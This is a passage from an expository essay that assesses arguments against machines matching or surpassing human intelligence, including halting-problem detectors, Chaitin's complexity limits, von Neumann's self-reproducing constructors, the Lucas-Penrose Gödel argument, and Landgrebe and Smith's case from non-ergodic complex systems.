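If S works on the four-state machines, the detector it prints after 50 rounds will miss the machine that stops at step 107, but the one it prints after 107 rounds will include every four-state machine that ever stops. S itself is only a few dozen lines long and contains no verdict on any machine, so the verdicts in the detectors came from running S.

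Ewert's best reply would be that S was the more powerful detector all along, since with unlimited time it would find every machine that halts. But we can easily extend S to run programs of every size, and it would then eventually confirm every program that halts, which no mathematician can do. By this measure the extended S is more powerful than any mathematician, so the measure has little to do with intelligence. It is fairer to compare what two systems can do in the same time. The printed detector can then beat its maker, because it looks up the answer at once, whereas S would have to start again and run for many rounds.

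A claim close to Ewert's is true. If a program can make a detector, then the program and the detector together can do at least as much as the detector alone. But this does not limit what a maker can make. Similarly, people who build a telescope can see as far as it allows, but that does not limit how powerful a telescope they can build.

### What chance and the world can add

S never reports that a machine will run forever, because a machine that is still running might stop at the next step. S could make such reports if it also searched for proofs, or if it were given a number from the table. Given the number 47,176,870, S can run any five-state machine for that many steps and, if the machine is still running, report that it will never stop. The number takes only 26 bits to write down, but it lets S determine whether any of the 63 trillion five-state machines will stop.

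S might even find a suitable number by luck. Suppose it picks an eight-digit number at random and declares that any five-state machine still running after that many steps will run forever. Any number from 47,176,870 upwards will do, so the result is accurate and complete with a probability of about 59%. (People who already know the answer supplied the choice of eight digits. Without it, the odds would depend on how S picked its numbers.) The guess doesn't require a more powerful detector. However, S has no way of knowing whether it guessed well, and if its number is too small, it will wrongly report that some machine never stops.

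A maker therefore needs a way to check its products, or some other source of information about which ones are good. Engineers can often get this information from the world, although Ewert assumes that they have to verify a system with their own powers of detection. An engineer who cannot tell a harmless mole from a cancer can train a network on photographs labelled with biopsy results. Because the information comes from the biopsies, the engineer's skill at judging moles does not limit the network's.

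*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) raises a related difficulty, that a system searching for better versions of itself would have trouble evaluating them. Rice's theorem implies that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This would apply to "very intelligent" if we could define it exactly. The system would indeed lack a perfect test for all programs, but it could still compare two particular programs by trying them out. A weak chess player can discover which of two chess programs is stronger by letting them play a thousand games. Such tests can mislead, especially if they cover too few kinds of case, and a system that relied on them would sometimes make itself worse.

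The same paper describes the "Munchausen obstacle", named after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. The intelligence a system needs to understand itself might grow exponentially with its complexity, so a system that could once analyse itself completely might lose that ability as it improved. This could slow a designer that needs to understand everything it changes. But the weak chess player does not need to understand either program to keep the better one.

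### The ceiling for a closed system

A system that receives no data or random numbers from outside does face a limit. In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Gregory Chaitin measures the complexity of an object, such as a string of digits, by the number of bits in the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record would print it.

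Chaitin proved that a set of axioms containing *N* bits of information cannot establish that any specific object has complexity greater than *N* + *c*, where *c* is a fixed number. The proof resembles the one for the halting problem. Suppose the axioms did establish this for some object. We could then write a program that contains the axioms, derives their consequences one by one until it reaches a proof that some object has complexity greater than *N* + *c*, and prints that object. The program needs *N* bits for the axioms and a fixed number for the rest, and we can choose *c* large enough to cover the rest. So a program of at most *N* + *c* bits would print an object that no program of that length can print, which is a contradiction.

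Another of Chaitin's theorems, about the halting probability Ω, applies directly to halting detectors. Ω is the chance that a program will eventually halt if we choose each of its bits by tossing a coin. The programs have to be in a format that shows where each one ends, as *Algorithmic information theory* explains. With the first *n* bits of Ω, we could work out whether each program of up to *n* bits halts. We would run all programs side by side, as S does, and add each program's probability to a running total when it halted. When the total reached the number given by those *n* bits, we could stop. Any program of up to *n* bits that had not halted by then never would, because its probability would push the total above Ω.

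Chaitin showed that axioms of *N* bits can determine at most *N* + *c′* bits of Ω, where *c′* is another fixed number. A closed system can keep certifying more cases for a very long time, but its starting information limits how much of Ω it can ever establish. This is probably the closest mathematics comes to the idea that nothing can give what it does not have.

The limit applies to information, not ability, so it is less restrictive than it sounds. The rules of Go fit on a page, and a program that starts with little more than those rules and a way of learning can come to play better than its authors. It improves mainly by computing consequences, as a person does when working out the ten-thousandth prime. The limit also applies only while the system is closed to outside information. A thousand-page book contains several million bits even after compression, and a machine that reads it can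 use information its makers never had. If human thought is computation, as Ewert believes, Chaitin's theorems limit a mathematician in a sealed room in the same way.

### Bringsjord's levels of computing power

Bringsjord's argument is about classes of machine. With Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, he wrote a chapter for Eden, Moor and colleagues' *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a collection of essays, in which the three examine Chalmers's premise that there will be human-level AI. They ask readers to suppose that:

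- people are information-processing machines more powerful than Turing machines;
- AI has only the power of Turing machines;
- the process of creating AI is itself something that a Turing machine could carry out.

Their example of a more powerful machine is the infinite-time Turing machine, an idealised device that can complete infinitely many steps and then continue. It could solve the halting problem for ordinary programs by running a program for infinitely many steps and then checking whether it had ever stopped. If people had powers like this and AI did not, AI could never equal them.

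The three authors need these suppositions only to be consistent with one another, and do not assert that they are true. If the suppositions are consistent, Chalmers's premise is not certain. This is correct but weak, because it means only that the failure of AI involves no contradiction, and Chalmers never said that it did. The authors also claim that the premise is open to reasonable doubt, because we cannot be confident that human minds stay within the limits of Turing machines. In a reply printed with the chapter, Michael Anissimov says that he can find no basis for thinking that people exceed those limits, and that cognitive science suggests they do not.

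As evidence, they wrote in 2012 that no machine could take the mathematical specification of a function and write a program to compute it, even for functions as simple as those in an introductory programming class. The writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge replied that this sounded feasible with the computers of the time. Language models now do it routinely for functions of that kind. The fact that nobody had yet done it in 2012 gave no support to the idea that a Turing machine could not do it.

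In his other 2012 paper, a commentary on Chalmers, Bringsjord argues that a system at the level of a Turing machine can never create one above that level. Chalmers denies that greater intelligence requires a higher level. He also points out that the argument covers only cases where a system creates something using nothing but its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If some physical process exceeds what a Turing machine can compute, an ordinary computer could control a factory that builds a device around that process. The instructions to the factory would be a finite text, and a Turing machine can print any finite text. The computer would not have to calculate what the finished device calculates.

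Chalmers's earlier point that engineers could presumably use any unusual process the brain relies on also counts against the chapter's assumption that AI has only the power of Turing machines.

### Whether the argument would rule out evolution

Ewert's premise is that only a more powerful detector can produce a detector. He describes evolution as a very simple computational process and infers that it could not have produced anything as capable as a person. Someone who thinks that people evolved by natural selection will instead conclude from our existence that the premise is false.

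These two inferences are equally valid, so the choice between them depends on how well the premise and evolution are each supported. Biologists have much independent evidence that people descend from simpler animals. Ewert's premise, by his own account, is a new interpretation of a theorem, and S is a very simple process that constructs accurate detectors. Natural selection is not a closed system either. A monkey that misjudges the distance to a branch may fall and leave no offspring, so over many generations facts about branches and distances affect which genes survive, without any mind having to verify the result.

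Human reproduction raises a similar problem. Parents with no gift for mathematics sometimes have a child who becomes a great mathematician. If every mind had to come from a more powerful one, this could not happen, and ability would decline with each generation. Ewert could say that children owe their abilities to the original design of the species, not to their parents' intelligence. But then parents can start a process that produces a mind without drawing on their own intelligence, and it is unclear why engineers' intelligence should limit what their machines can become.

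### Von Neumann's answer

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann considered how a machine could build another more complicated than itself. He saw that this looks impossible, because the builder seems to need a full plan of the product as well as the equipment to carry out the plan. The builder should therefore be the more complicated of the two, and each generation should be simpler than the last. Barry McMullin's *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* (2000) sets out von Neumann's solution in a compact notation. A slightly simplified version follows.

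Let *m* be any machine that can be built from a certain stock of parts, and let *d*(*m*) be a description of it in code, such as a pattern of holes on a tape. A general constructor, *u*, reads a description and assembles the machine described:

*u* + *d*(*m*) → *m*

The plus sign means that the two things are together, and the arrow means "produces". Like Turing's universal computer, the constructor does not have to grow when *m* does, because a longer tape can describe a larger machine. A constructor of modest size can therefore build things much bigger than itself.

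But if we give *u* its own description, it builds a second *u* without a tape, and the new machine can build nothing. We cannot solve this by adding a description of the tape to the tape, since the longer tape would need a longer description, and so on without end. Von Neumann's solution was to use the tape in two ways. The constructor first decodes it, following it as instructions. Then it copies it hole by hole, without interpreting it, and gives the copy to the new machine. If *u* now includes the copying equipment, we have:

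*u* + *d*(*m*) → *m* + *d*(*m*)

Putting *u* in place of *m* gives a machine that reproduces itself:

*u* + *d*(*u*) → *u* + *d*(*u*)

The important step is to describe a constructor that has something extra attached. Let *m* now be a camera, and suppose that *u* has none. Then:

*u* + *d*(*u* + *m*) → (*u* + *m*) + *d*(*u* + *m*)

The parent is a constructor with a tape. The offspring has everything the parent had, including the same tape, plus a working camera. It can also build more machines with cameras.

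This is consistent with Chaitin's theorem, because the parent's tape already contained the information needed to make a camera. The offspring has more working parts and can do more, but contains no more information. New information has to come from elsewhere, and von Neumann pointed to accidental changes to the tape. If an accident damages the part that describes *u*, the offspring will probably not work. If it alters the description of *m*, the offspring may have a different attachment, and later generations will inherit the difference because *u* copies the tape as well as decoding it. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, translating it to make proteins and copying it for their offspring, although von Neumann worked out his scheme before anyone knew this.

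Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build ones that are equally or more complicated. This resembles Turing's picture of the atomic pile, but von Neumann also described how the growth could happen. He later designed a constructor in detail for an imaginary world of square cells, each with 29 possible states. Arthur Burks completed and published the work after von Neumann's death.

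The construction refutes the general claim that a machine can build only machines simpler than itself. It does not show that complexity will grow. Most accidental changes do nothing useful, and a population of such machines might break down or run out of parts long before a useful change appeared. Von Neumann also admitted that he had no exact definition of complexity, and whatever the definition, a more complicated machine need not be more intelligent. The extra part *m* could be a better learning system or a lump of lead, and *u* would build and copy either in the same way.

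## The argument from Gödel's theorem

Von Neumann's construction does not rule out that every machine, however complicated, has a weakness that people do not share. Several philosophers and scientists have claimed that a theorem the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 shows such a weakness. If they are right, no program can do everything that a human mathematician does, so no universal computer can fully simulate a brain.

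### The sentence that a system cannot prove

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences, stated so exactly that a machine can check any proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which covers the addition and multiplication of whole numbers. A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. J. B. Rosser strengthened Gödel's first incompleteness theorem to show that any consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic cannot prove or disprove some sentence of arithmetic.

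Gödel found a way to turn statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Suppose we give the symbol "0" the number 1 and the symbol "=" the number 2. We can code the sentence "0 = 0" as 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and recover it by factorising 90. We can number proofs in a similar way. Because checking a proof is mechanical, "this number codes a proof of that sentence" becomes a claim of arithmetic, which the system can express.

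The next task is to make a sentence refer to itself. Take a formula with a blank, *x*, and fill the blank with the formula's own number. Let *D*(*x*) be the number of the sentence that results when we do this to formula number *x*. Now consider the formula "The system does not prove the sentence numbered *D*(*x*)", and suppose that its own number is *k*. Filling its blank with *k* gives Gödel's sentence, G:

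The system does not prove the sentence numbered *D*(*k*).

But *D*(*k*) is the number of the sentence we get by putting *k* into formula *k*, and that sentence is G. So G is true exactly when the system does not prove G.

If the system did prove G, it could also check that proof, and so prove that a proof of G exists. That is the negation of G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore does not prove G, which means that G is true. A sound system cannot disprove G either, since it proves only truths. (Rosser used a more complicated sentence to get the same result from consistency alone.)

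Most of this reasoning can be carried out within the system, so the system can prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which is impossible if it is consistent. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Lucas's argument and Penrose's

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

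1. A machine works by definite rules, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it cannot produce the Gödel sentence of that system.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true. (Here the human sees what the machine cannot prove.)
4. The machine therefore cannot do everything a mind can do.
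5. The same is true of any other machine, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, but Lucas points out that the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence. Building in a routine that keeps adding such sentences does not help, because the routine is also a definite rule. Turing wrote in 1950 that a person who defeats one machine in this way has not defeated all machines at once. Lucas replies that he does not need to defeat them all at once, because he is asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. He grants that a machine might outdo a human mind in nearly every respect. So even if his argument succeeded, machines might learn faster than people and design better successors.

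The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and gave a new version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Lucas needs the person to know that the machine's system is consistent. Penrose tries to get this from the supposition that the person is the machine. As Penrose (1996) restates it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method of mathematical proof that people could in principle use. For short, "I am F".
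2. Our methods of proof are sound. So if I am F, then F is sound, and so is F′, the system we get by adding the statement "I am F" to F.
3. If I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ must therefore be true. (Here the human sees what F′ cannot prove.)
4. But F′ should be able to prove anything that I can work out by supposing that I am F.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, and the same reasoning applies to any other system.

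### Whether we can know that we are consistent

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised the basic objection in 1960, against an earlier argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. A person can use Gödel's reasoning to show only that the machine's Gödel sentence is true if the machine is consistent. The machine can prove that too, as Chalmers (1995) also points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*. The person has an advantage only if they know that the machine is consistent.

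It can be very hard to know whether a formal system is consistent. The Harvard philosopher Peter Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example of Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis added as an axiom. The hypothesis is an unproved conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and there is a million-dollar prize for settling it. If it is false, Peano arithmetic can prove that it is false, so the enlarged system is consistent only if the hypothesis is true. The system's Gödel sentence is true only if the system is consistent, so anyone who could see that the sentence was true would have settled the hypothesis.

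Lucas and Penrose could answer that an idealised mathematician with unlimited time would be able to tell whether a formal system is consistent. But a mind that could do this for every formal system could also solve the halting problem. Koellner objects that nobody can start by assuming such an ability when arguing that minds can do more than machines.

Lucas reports that Putnam also suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines. Gödel's theorem does not apply to an inconsistent system, which can prove every sentence, true or false. Lucas replies that people do not assert everything, and that they give up a contradiction when they notice it. He regards their inconsistencies as mistakes, like a machine's occasional malfunctions. He adds that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. This is a good reason to try to be consistent, but it does not guarantee that we succeed.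 Lucas himself notes that the ordinary way of thinking about sets seemed like common sense but turned out to be inconsistent.

Lucas also holds that a mind can properly conclude that it is consistent, but that a consistent machine cannot. In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) disputes the claim about machines. He treats consistency as an endless series of statements: 0 does not code a proof of a contradiction, 1 does not, and so on. He argues that Peano arithmetic can verify a procedure that finds a proof of every statement in the series, although it cannot prove the single sentence that covers all numbers. Artemov thinks this dismantles the Lucas-Penrose argument. That seems too strong, because the Gödel sentence remains unprovable and Lucas's second step still holds. If Artemov is right, though, a machine can verify its own consistency in at least one reasonable sense.

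Penrose's new argument also relies on our knowing that our own methods are sound. Chalmers argues that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself. Suppose a reasoner is certain that she never believes a contradiction, and can tell what she believes. Let S be the sentence "I do not believe S". If she believed S, she would believe that she believed it, and so would believe a contradiction. She is certain that this never happens, so she concludes that she does not believe S. But this conclusion is S itself, so she believes S after all. Nothing in this reasoning assumes that she is a machine. Chalmers concludes that Penrose should have rejected the assumption that we know we are sound, rather than the assumption that we are machines. Perhaps we are sound but cannot know it beyond all doubt.

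Penrose answers that the contradiction disappears if we consider only statements of the form "this computation never stops", which excludes "I do not believe S". He describes an imaginary believer that judges every statement of that form correctly and trusts its own judgements without contradiction. The example works, but the believer can solve the halting problem, so it is not a computer. Someone who thinks that people are computers can still deny that we know our methods to be sound, even for these statements.

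### A machine that cannot identify its own program

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf suggested that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one. If someone handed you a billion-line program and said it captured all your mathematical reasoning, you could construct its Gödel sentence, but you couldn't tell by introspection that the program was yours, or by reading it that it was consistent. Chalmers adds that a program simulating a brain might be a large network that takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no", rather than a list of axioms and rules. If brain scans later identified the program as yours, that knowledge would come from outside the program's own resources, so the program could accept its Gödel sentence on that evidence without contradiction.

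Lucas described the debate as a game in which the mechanist must specify a machine before the critic looks for its weakness. This rule gives the critic an advantage, because a machine could match the mind even if nobody could specify it.

Penrose accepts that such an unknowable algorithm is logically possible, but he finds it far-fetched. He doubts that natural selection could have produced an algorithm that handles advanced set theory, because our ancestors did not survive by doing set theory. He also argues that if people built a mathematical robot, they would know how its learning procedures worked, even if the finished program was too complicated to follow. But selection might have favoured general abilities, such as following an argument and noticing patterns, that also turned out to be useful in set theory. And people can know how they trained a network without knowing that everything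 it will assert is true.

### What follows from the theorem

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion from his own theorem. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number solutions to equations that no human mind could ever solve, or both.

Suppose that some machine produces exactly the mathematical truths that an idealised human mind can prove. The machine's Gödel sentence is true, but the machine cannot prove it, so the mind cannot either. Because the sentence is true, the mind also cannot disprove it, and so can never settle whether it is true. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses any machine, but he did not claim to have proved this.

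Koellner examined the argument in a formal system that combines arithmetic with axioms about truth and about what an idealised mind can prove. The axioms are very generous to Lucas and Penrose. The idealised mind knows every truth of elementary logic, for example, even though most of these are too long to write down with all the particles in the observable universe. In this setting, Gödel's either-or conclusion is a theorem. William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson proved the other results that Koellner uses:

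| Claim | Does it contradict the axioms? |
|---|---|
| Some machine matches the idealised mind | No (Reinhardt) |
| The mind knows that some machine matches it | No (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine that the mind knows to match it | Yes (Reinhardt) |

In the same way, you can know that a lottery has a winning ticket without knowing which ticket it is. Koellner suggests that people may have thought they had refuted mechanism because they overlooked this difference. The results do not prove mechanism, but they mean that anyone who wants to refute it needs assumptions beyond these axioms. Koellner finds no such assumptions in Lucas or in the early Penrose.

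Penrose's new argument needs a richer account of truth. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) provides one and shows that the argument is invalid in it. In that system too, nobody can prove or refute either half of Gödel's conclusion. In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Johannes Stern finds that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of the argument. He constructs a theory in which Penrose's general strategy works, but considers the resulting argument implausible.

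The argument concerns an idealised mind. A real person proves finitely many theorems in a lifetime, and some program could print exactly those. The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised this point against Penrose, who answered that whoever wrote the program would first need to understand which answers were correct. This is a fair objection to treating the program as an explanation of understanding, but Penrose thereby concedes that a computer could produce any person's actual output.

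### Machines that make mistakes

In a 1947 lecture, Turing said that theorems like Gödel's come close to showing that an infallible machine cannot be intelligent. But they do not limit how much intelligence a fallible machine might display. Human mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new methods, and Turing thought it unfair to demand more of a machine.

Gödel's theorem concerns a fixed, consistent system. Consider a machine that guesses, asserts some of its guesses, and withdraws those that lead to trouble. The list of everything it has ever asserted may contain contradictions, so the theorem does not apply to that list. Lucas replies that a fallible, self-correcting machine is still subject to Gödel's result, presumably because the statements it finally keeps are consistent. But the usual form of the theorem covers only lists that a program can print, and there may be no program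 that can print the statements the machine finally keeps, because it might withdraw tomorrow something it has asserted for years. One of Reinhardt's theorems covers other lists too, but it applies only if the mathematician can prove that everything on the list is true, so Putnam's objection applies again.

Current AI systems for mathematics often combine a fallible program with a reliable one. A language model writes a proposed proof in a formal language, and a separate checker, such as Lean, verifies each step. If the checker finds an error, the model can try again. With any consistent axioms, this arrangement will never certify the checker's Gödel sentence. A human mathematician who had to satisfy the same checker would face the same limit.

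The model can also propose different axioms. Suppose the checker accepts only proofs in Peano arithmetic, and the model suggests moving to a stronger system that also describes sets of whole numbers. The stronger system can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and a checker for that system can verify the proof. Koellner describes mathematicians moving from arithmetic to stronger and stronger theories in this way. Each move requires someone to trust axioms that the weaker system cannot justify. Models may be worse than people at judging which axioms to trust, but Gödel's theorem does not imply that they must be.

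*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) examines limits on AI systems that must be both accurate and trusted. It distinguishes its aim from that of Lucas and Penrose, and does not try to show that human reasoning differs from that of every AI system.

Penrose accepts that mathematicians make mistakes, but stresses that they can correct them by comparing their work with an ideal of correct proof. He asks how people could recognise this ideal if they were only computers, since he thinks the ideal is beyond computation. But a system can approach an ideal it can never reach, as chess programs approach perfect play.

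### Non-computable physics in the brain

Penrose concludes that physics must include a process that no computer can simulate. If mathematicians' brains obey the laws of nature and can do what no algorithm can, those laws cannot all be computable. No known physical process is clearly of this kind, so he expects a future theory that unites quantum mechanics with gravity to describe one.

A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several possible states. When someone measures it, only one of these states appears, and in standard theory the choice is random. Penrose proposes that a superposition of different arrangements of mass is unstable and collapses into one of them without any measurement. With the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, he suggests that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Their theory is called orchestrated objective reduction,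 or Orch OR. New Scientist (2024) summarises it as the claim that such collapses give rise to consciousness. The claims that matter for Penrose's argument about mathematics are that the outcome is selected in a non-computable way and that this selection changes the strength of connections between neurons.

Penrose's argument requires very unusual physics. Gödel's style of reasoning also applies to an imaginary computer with a device that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs, so Penrose holds that the missing physical theory must go beyond such machines too, and beyond many still more powerful ones. He thinks this shows how mysterious understanding is. It could also mean that the argument proves too much, since it would rule out almost any exactly described mechanism as an account of the mind.

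The evidence for quantum effects in microtubules has grown but is still limited. The physicist Max Tegmark argued in 2000 that quantum states in the warm brain would break down far too quickly to affect thought. Hameroff's page at the University of Arizona disputes this, citing vibrations in microtubules at ordinary temperatures and quantum behaviour in the proteins plants use for photosynthesis. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, argues from earlier experiments that inhaled anaesthetics act on microtubules. This would fit the theory, but anaesthetics could act on microtubules without any quantum process. The Debrief's *Quantum Consciousness* notes that nearly all the evidence comes from simplified laboratory systems, not living human brains.

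Finding long-lasting quantum states in living neurons would not show that the brain is non-computable, because an ordinary computer can simulate standard quantum processes, however slowly. Penrose admitted in 1996 that his reasons for expecting the collapse of quantum states to be non-computable were far from conclusive. In similar theories by other physicists, collapse is purely random, and a computer with a source of random numbers could imitate it. Penrose suggests that scientists could test a new theory by its other predictions and then work out whether it was computable, much as they judge whether a theory is deterministic, but there is no complete theory to test yet.

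If Penrose is right, a digital computer could not reproduce everything a human mathematician does. But engineers might be able to build a device that used the same physics as the brain, as Chalmers argued about unusual brain processes in general. Penrose holds that collapse depends on how mass is arranged, and he gives no reason why only proteins could arrange it suitably. A device with silicon parts might do so too, although it would be more than a computer running a program. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between objections to the idea that consciousness depends on computation and objections to conscious digital machines.

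In 1961 Lucas allowed that a sufficiently complicated system of valves and relays might come to answer its own Gödel question correctly. He would then have said that its builders had created a mind, and that the system was no longer a machine in his sense of the word.

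## The argument that human intelligence cannot be modelled or learned by a computer

Landgrebe and Smith hold that no one could write or train a program that does what a brain does, even if everything a brain does is computable. They are strict materialists and, unlike Penrose, do not look for new physics in the brain. They argue instead that brains belong to a class of systems that mathematics cannot describe well enough.

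### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue roughly as follows:

1. An artificial general intelligence would need to be at least about as intelligent as a person.
2. The only way to engineer one is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
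5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. Artificial general intelligence is therefore impossible.

They apply the same reasoning to animals and conclude that nobody will engineer a machine with the general intelligence of a crow. They also conclude that machines will not design ever more intelligent successors. They argue that a machine would at first need people's help to do this, and that only a general intelligence could persuade people to help. But engineers who already want better machines need no persuading, so a system without general intelligence might still contribute a great deal to its successor.

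Landgrebe and Smith distinguish complex systems from merely complicated ones. A mechanical clock may have hundreds of parts, but a few equations predict what it will do. They call such systems logic systems. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, identifies seven features of complex systems in their book. The parts and boundaries of a complex system change, and different kinds of part interact in different ways. Several physical forces act on it together, a supply of energy keeps it away from equilibrium, and its surroundings affect how it works. It is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones. It is also non-ergodic, and Landgrebe and Smith base the formal core of their argument on this feature in their 2026 paper.

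### Ergodic and non-ergodic processes

Roughly speaking, a process is ergodic if its average over a long time agrees with its average over many cases. For example, if one person throws a die a million times, and a million people each throw a die once, both averages will be close to 3.5.

For an exact definition, take a system whose state changes step by step according to a rule *T*, and suppose that the probability of each set of states stays the same from step to step. A region of states is invariant if the system can neither leave it nor enter it from outside. The system is ergodic if every invariant region has a probability of either 0 or 1, so that its states do not fall into separate regions that each matter. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that, in an ergodic system, the following holds for almost every starting state *x* as *n* grows:

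(1/*n*) × [*f*(*x*) + *f*(*Tx*) + … + *f*(*T*ⁿ⁻¹*x*)] → E[*f*]

Here *f* is any measurable quantity with a finite average, *Tx* is the state one step after *x*, and E[*f*] is the average of *f* over all states, weighted by their probabilities. A process is non-ergodic with respect to *f* if there is some chance that the long-run average of *f* along a single history does not exist or differs from E[*f*].

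Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a bottle of water. If the water is at rest and in perfect equilibrium, every molecule is equally likely, over time, to be anywhere in the bottle. This stops being true if someone heats or shakes the bottle.

They take a numerical example from Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1.05, which suggests growth of 5% a round. A player who starts with $100 has four equally likely results after two rounds:

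| First round | Second round | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| win | win | $225 |
| win | lose | $90 |
| lose | win | $90 |
| lose | lose | $36 |

The average is $110.25, which matches two rounds of 5% growth, but three of the four players have lost money. In the long run a player wins about half the rounds, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9. The typical growth factor per round is therefore √0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5%. After 100 rounds the average wealth is about $13,150, but the typical player has 52 cents, and about 86% of players have less than they started with. A few extremely lucky players account for the high average.

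### Why training data might never be enough

Good results in training predict later performance only if there is no distribution shift, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that there always is one. They say that human intelligence and its surroundings are both non-ergodic, so later cases will always include some that the training source did not contain. In their view, nobody can ever take an adequate sample of intelligent behaviour, and even excellent results in training guarantee nothing about later performance.

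But a process can be non-ergodic without producing any unfamiliar cases. In the gamble, the two factors and their probabilities never change, so someone who watches a few hundred rounds can estimate them and predict that most players will end up poor. A simpler example is a bag with two coins, one of which lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. You draw one coin and keep tossing it. Averaged over both coins, half of all tosses are heads, but your own tosses will settle near 90% or near 10%, so the process is non-ergodic. It is also easy to learn, because if you guess which coin you have from the majority of your first nine tosses, you will be right more than 99.9% of the time.

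Landgrebe and Smith say that the gamble is much simpler than real complex systems, and that success in modelling it does not carry over to those systems. If so, something other than non-ergodicity makes real systems hard to model. The best explanation is that they keep changing. People coin words, invent machines and drop old habits, so a model trained on last year's text will have to handle things that were absent from that text.

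A trained system has no guarantee of succeeding on new cases, but how much this matters depends on what those cases have in common with the old ones. Someone who learned to drive in London has no guarantee of driving safely in Madrid either, yet most people manage. The lack of a guarantee doesn't show that the system will fail, which is what Landgrebe and Smith's argument requires.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with constantly renewed material will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of words, or pieces of words, that are absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false. There are 10⁶⁰ ways to choose twenty words in order from a list of a thousand, so almost every long question is new to the language model that answers it. They presumably mean sequences that are new in some deeper way. Results on such sequences would be evidence about present systems,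 though leaked test questions make the results hard to measure. They accept that a faulty test does not show that an ability is absent.

### What they concede about networks and physics

Defenders of neural networks often appeal to the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. The 1989 versions require only a single layer between input and output. Suppose such a network has to square a number *x* between 0 and 1. Each unit in the middle layer can act as a switch that turns on when *x* passes a certain value and then adds a fixed amount to the output, so the output rises in steps. Ten switches can keep it within 0.1 of the right answer, and a hundred can keep it within 0.01.

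The example also shows why the range must be bounded. At *x* = 3, where the right answer is 9, the ten-step staircase still gives about 0.9. Landgrebe and Smith grant that large networks have enough capacity, but they object that living systems do not stay within a bounded range. They also point out that the theorem concerns a fixed function, and that in a changing world there may be no fixed function to approximate.

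Many tasks whose right answers change over time can still be described by a fixed function if the input includes more of the context. For example, no fixed function can always answer "Who is the prime minister?" from the question alone, but one could answer it from the question and that day's newspaper. This does not show that training could find every such function, and a newspaper may describe something for which no earlier example is any help.

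Landgrebe and Smith answer the argument from physics along similar lines. They regard the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle as a conjecture that modern physics does not support, but they think their thesis would hold even if the principle were true, because nobody can measure everything needed to simulate a brain from the laws of quantum mechanics. We would need to know the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the exact form of their interactions, and the same for the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information.

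Landgrebe and Smith are surely right that nobody can match a brain exactly, but an emulation of the kind Chalmers describes only has to match it to within its ordinary background noise. They also argue that an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single history and would not predict the changing world around it. But a living brain cannot predict that world either. If the simulation received the same signals as the brain and responded in the same way, it would cope as well as the person did.

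Their thesis is therefore about whether people can obtain the models. They say that the models' "in-practice unobtainability" is compatible with simulation being possible in principle. So the thesis could be true even if all three premises of the case for possibility in principle were true.

### Whether they have proved an impossibility

Landgrebe and Smith state the claim more strongly in their book. They distinguish what is impossible with present technology, what would break the laws of physics, and what is impossible "for a priori reasons of mathematics". They mostly mean the mathematical kind, such as writing a program that solves the halting problem. They also compare general machine intelligence to a perpetual motion machine.

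Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that they give no such proof. The proof that no program can solve the halting problem derives a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, but nobody has derived one from the assumption that someone obtains a good enough model of a brain. A perpetual motion machine would break well-established laws of physics, and Rapaport finds no comparable law against machine intelligence.

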